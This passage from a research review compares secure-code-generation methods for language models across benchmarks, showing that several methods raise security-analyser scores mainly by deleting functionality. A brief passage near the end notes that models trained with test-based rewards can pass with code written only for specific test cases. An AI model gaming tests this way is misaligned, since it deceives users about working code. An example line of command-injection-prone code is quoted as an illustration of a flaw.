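The comparison covered five open models that the methods' developers had used or that were similar in size to those: StarCoder-1B, CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. It also covered GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but only with PromSec, because the other three methods need access to a model's weights or decoding, which OpenAI does not offer.

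The tasks are Python functions from two collections. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with functional tests. The other, SecCodePLT, lacked suitable tests, so the researchers had a language model write inputs for 1,201 of its tasks and ran the reference solutions to get the expected outputs. They call the result SecCodePLT+. A program counted as secure only if the analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer all found no security problems.

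Besides the joint pass rate, they used a score called SAFE that gives partial credit for function:

SAFE = secure · (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secure is 1 or 0, and p is the share of functional tests the program passes. A secure program that passes half its functional tests scores 0.38. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* also uses this score, but it replaces the analysers with security tests and warns that the two sets of results are not comparable.

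### What CodeQL alone would have shown

CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, with or without a security method. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL passed 98.8% of the programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. The analysers also gave conflicting results on whether methods helped. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec made DeepSeek-Coder's and Mistral's code less secure according to Bearer but more secure according to Bandit. Dai and colleagues reproduced the CodeQL results that the methods' developers had reported on their own test sets, so the problem with CodeQL arises on tasks outside those sets.

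The researchers then inspected a sample of programs that Mistral had written with SVEN. They describe 44 programs, but their table accounts for 42, of which 21 had a flaw. CodeQL caught two of the 21, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Bearer also flagged six secure programs. Two language models did no better at identifying the flawed programs. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42 programs, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged 38.

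### Function and security together

The results for PromSec on BigCodeBench show how a method can raise security scores and still leave users worse off.

| Share of programs, before → after PromSec | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No CodeQL warning | 99.0% → 99.1% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| No Bandit warning | 75.4% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| No Bearer warning | 64.5% → 73.3% | 64.0% → 68.6% |
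| Works | 50.8% → 31.7% | 60.4% → 46.2% |
| Works, with no warning from any analyser | 32.2% → 24.5% | 37.7% → 35.6% |

The joint pass rate fell significantly for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4o. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5's SAFE score fell by 28%, but the scores it gives, 0.4445 and 0.381, amount to a 14% fall.

The joint pass rate on BigCodeBench differed significantly from the unmodified model's in 15 of the 21 combinations of method and model. Constrained decoding raised the rate for CodeLlama and Mistral. According to the paper, the other 13 significant changes were losses. PromSec cut the rate by more than half for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. SafeCoder lowered it significantly for four of the five open models, but its effect on Qwen2.5-Coder was not significant.

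Even the two gains are doubtful. The researchers chose the required and forbidden phrases after scanning the unmodified model's code, so the constraints targeted flaws they had already found. They also corrected faulty indentation in the constrained output of only these two models, which may explain part of the improvement.

On SecCodePLT+, at most three of the 21 differences in the joint pass rate were significant. This is only weak evidence that the methods have no effect, because almost all attempts failed. GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of the tasks and 4.0% securely, so the joint pass rate had little room to fall.

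### How a program loses function and looks safer

In one BigCodeBench task, a function has to create a given number of text files in a directory and write a random digit into each. DeepSeek-Coder's original function worked, but the analysers flagged it. With constrained decoding, the model kept the imports and the function's first line but left out the code that creates the files. The resulting code passed every security check even though it did nothing useful.

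Dai and colleagues categorized the BigCodeBench cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's code first worked but had a security flaw, then became "secure" but stopped working. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Cases | Deleted the risky code | Nonsense output | Unrelated to the task | Flaw still there, but missed | Other, such as a missing import |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
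| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion accounts for 143 of the 183 cases. The nonsense included the word "task" repeated over and over.

Some of the deleted "flaws" may not have been flaws. The function that creates files counts as vulnerable because its caller chooses the directory, but the task requires that. The paper's example of a flaw that CodeQL missed has the same problem, since the task is to run a backup script supplied by the caller and the supposed flaw is that the function runs it. A method can remove such a "flaw" only by removing the feature, so these labels exaggerate the conflict between functionality and security.

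The methods also broke some programs that had been secure and working. With SVEN, 34% of Qwen2.5-Coder's secure, working BigCodeBench programs stopped working, as did 72% of Mistral's. These percentages don't count programs that became secure and working. With GPT-4o, PromSec broke about 72 of 430 secure, working programs, but the total fell only to 406, so it must also have produced about 50 new ones. The highest percentage, 80% for StarCoder with constrained decoding, appears to come from only five programs, four of which broke.

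Occasionally a method introduced a flaw. Asked to copy a spreadsheet and read the copy, Qwen2.5-Coder originally wrote secure code. With constrained decoding, it pasted the file names into a system command, which opens the way to command injection:

```python
os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')
```

### Broken code and informal requests in later re-tests

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested three of the same methods on Python tasks whose tests cover both function and security. CodeQL passed 66% of SVEN's programs, 65% of SafeCoder's and 98.5% of PromSec's, but only 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3% passed the tests. The paper also reports higher "consensus" rates, which are supposed to count only programs that pass these tests and every other check. A rate defined that way cannot be higher than the test pass rate, so the test results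 are the safer figures.

In one case, PromSec rewrote a function that reads data from a web request. The new version treated the request as a simple dictionary and crashed as soon as it ran, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure. In another, PromSec wrote code that correctly generated a strong encryption key, but as a standalone script, so the tests could not find the function the task required.

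Tessa and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in the prompts as informal questions from a novice. The share of programs that passed the tests fell to 2.1% for SVEN, 1.3% for SafeCoder and 4.8% for PromSec. SafeCoder often returned nothing, and produced code for 46% of the expected programs, down from 73%. But the researchers did not test the unmodified models, which may also do worse with informal prompts. Each method also ran on a different model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

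Lunghi and colleagues compared PromSec with an unmodified model. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on RiskyPy, only 1.4% of PromSec's programs worked. Every analyser-based method they tested reduced the share of working programs on these tasks, by 2.7 to 71.2 percentage points. Three separate groups have now found that PromSec breaks a large share of its programs. In its original evaluation, PromSec had appeared to preserve function because the code's structure was very similar before and after repair and the code passed all 20 automated tests.

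### More favourable results on CodeGuard+

Other methods do better on tasks closer to those they were developed for. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on six open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. It used 17 CodeGuard+ tasks with flaw types from SVEN's training data and 12 tasks with four other flaw types. The percentages below are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results. SCoDE is another method that steers decoding.

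| Method | Works | Works and secure | Works and secure, other flaw types | Training, GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 62% | 52% | – |
| SVEN | 81% | 66% | 60% | 0.3–0.7 |
| SafeCoder | 82% | 72% | 74% | 6.8–16.7 |
| CoSec | 81% | 62% | 54% | 0.2–0.4 |
| SCoDE | 77% | 65% | 47% | 1.9–4.8 |
| DeepGuard | 78% | 70% | 43% | 0.5–1.4 |
| SecVecCoder | 89% | 79% | 71% | 0.7–1.8 |

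SafeCoder raised the joint pass rate for all six models. This is consistent with the losses Dai and colleagues reported, because the 17 tasks overlap with the ones SVEN's developers used, and CodeQL was the only security check. BigCodeBench covers a much wider range of programming, where training on a few kinds of function is more likely to make a model perform worse.

SecVecCoder is the researchers' own method. It uses Localized Preference Optimization to train one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer insecure code. It then combines their weights with those of the original model:

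W = W_base + (W_sec − W_base) − 1.5 · (W_vul − W_base)

The method moves the model towards the secure copy and away from the insecure one. The researchers chose the factor 1.5 because it gave the best average on the same 17 tasks, which inflates the method's score on them. A single task also changes a model's score by almost six percentage points. The result on the other 12 tasks is better evidence, since the researchers didn't use those tasks to choose the factor.

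SafeCoder's training data included examples of three of the four other flaw types, so its 74% on them does not measure how well it handles unseen flaws. On flaw types that DeepGuard had not seen, its working code was usually secure, but the share of programs that worked fell from 60% to 47%, which left its joint pass rate below the unmodified model's. DeepGuard did not show this weakness on familiar flaws, where its developers reported a joint rate of 80.8% with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Wang and colleagues measured 80.5%.

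CoSec barely changed the joint pass rate and roughly doubled the time needed to generate code. Its developers had measured a slowdown of 18% to 27%.

### Larger models, unseen flaws and other languages

Three of SafeCoder's developers, including both creators of SVEN, later worked on the method in *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which tested function and security together. The researchers selected 1,327 ordinary coding problems that might lead to vulnerabilities. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solved them under detailed instructions to list possible CWE types and guard against them. The researchers then trained other reasoning models to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code without those instructions.

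They trained four models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The best, QwQ 32B, improved its joint pass rate on CWEval from 48.2% to 62.2%, and the average gain across the models was 9.3 points. On BaxBench, the average gain was only 2.3 points, although the secure share of working applications rose by 23.3 points. If the share of applications that worked had stayed the same, those two figures would mean that only about one in ten worked. But more than 18% of QwQ's applications both worked and were secure before security training, so the training probably reduced the share that worked. Scores on general programming problems changed by between −6.8% and +2%.

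PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.9% on CWEval in the same tests. About 48% of its programs worked, and 64.1% of those were secure. PurpCode started from a model without built-in reasoning, so the gap does not isolate the effect of its security training.

After SecPI training on Python problems alone, the models gained 4.5 to 14.0 points on CWEval tasks in other languages. QwQ also improved on memory flaws after training only on injection flaws, but the size of that gain is uncertain. The paper reports it as both 8.9 and 9.9 points, and its table shows a joint pass rate higher than the secure share of working code, which is impossible.

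Other evidence on transfer is thinner:

- Retrieval in *RESCUE* raised scores by an average of 3.9 points on 42 CodeGuard+ tasks with flaw types missing from its collection, almost as much as its overall gain. The improvement ranged from 0.9 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite to 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B.
- The high score that Gadey and colleagues reported for SEEK on unlinked flaw types rests on very few tasks. Many types had only one, so a single success counted as 100%.
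- *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trained models on C and C++ alone and found fewer vulnerabilities in their Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby code. It measured function separately, on HumanEval, which is how SafeCoder's losses had escaped notice.

The choice of analyser can also determine whether a method appears to work on a new kind of model. Diffusion language models refine a whole program over several passes, so a decoder can correct code early in the file. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an analyser adapted to unfinished programs raised the joint pass rate of Dream-Coder 7B from 14.7% to 24.7%. Bandit and Semgrep each raised it to 17.3%, and CodeQL timed out and produced no gain.

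### Existing projects

The comparisons above mostly use single functions, but *RealSec-bench* (2026) tested five models on tasks from real projects. Retrieval helped the models write working code but had almost no effect on its security. General security guidelines did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities and often led to code that did not compile.

Existing code can affect security more than many methods reportedly improve it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, the average gap between secure and insecure surrounding code was 35.4% in C and C++ projects but 7.8% for web backends, where the neighbouring applications served only as examples. SecureVibe's training on whole tasks has helped in this setting, but most features are still broken or insecure.

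### The families side by side

Code loses some functionality under every family of methods. Even the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini solved 6.2% and 4.1% fewer general programming problems in Wang and colleagues' tests when the prompt asked for security. In reinforcement learning, adding functional tests to the reward does not rule out poor code. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that a model can pass these tests with code written only for particular test cases.

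The table collects results from this and earlier sections. The figures come from different benchmarks and models, so each can be compared only with its own baseline.

| Family | What it needs | What was measured | Best evidence on the joint pass rate | Cost | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security instructions | Text in the prompt | Single functions, web backends, existing projects | Agent told the exact flaw type, SusVibes: 11.8% → 15.1% | A longer prompt | Little effect when the model cannot place or write the protection |
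| Retrieved examples | A collection of flaws and fixes | Mostly single functions | SEEK with Gemma 4 31B, CodeGuard+: 64.7% → 77.5% | Extra model calls for each request | Wrong prediction of the likely flaw |
| Check and repair | An analyser or reviewer | Single functions, web backends | PromSec with GPT-3.5, BigCodeBench: 32.2% → 24.5% | Several rewrites for each request | Code that silences the analyser and does not work |
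| Fine-tuning on matched pairs | Model weights, pairs of programs | Single functions | SafeCoder with CodeLlama-7B, CWEval: 13.8% → 7.4%; six newer models, CodeGuard+: 62% → 72% | Up to 17 GPU-hours for models of up to 7 billion parameters | Lost function on less familiar tasks |
| Fine-tuning on security reasoning | Model weights, a teacher model | Single functions, web backends | SecPI with QwQ 32B, CWEval: 48.2% → 62.2% | Under $100 | Small gains on whole applications |
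| Reinforcement learning | Model weights, coding requests, an accurate scorer | Single functions, web backends, existing projects | SRCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval in C and C++: 28.9% → 38.5% | About 60 GPU-hours for SRCode, plus a large teacher model | Rewards that rise without better code |
| Guided decoding | Token probabilities, plus phrases or a small model | Single functions | CoSec with six models, CodeGuard+: 62% → 62% | About twice the generation time for CoSec | Dependence on foreseen flaws or a weak guide |
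| Changes to activations | Internal activations, matched pairs | Single functions | DeepGuard, which also uses fine-tuning, with six models, CodeGuard+: 62% → 70% | Up to 1.4 GPU-hours and 5% to 15% slower generation for DeepGuard | Lost function on other flaw types |
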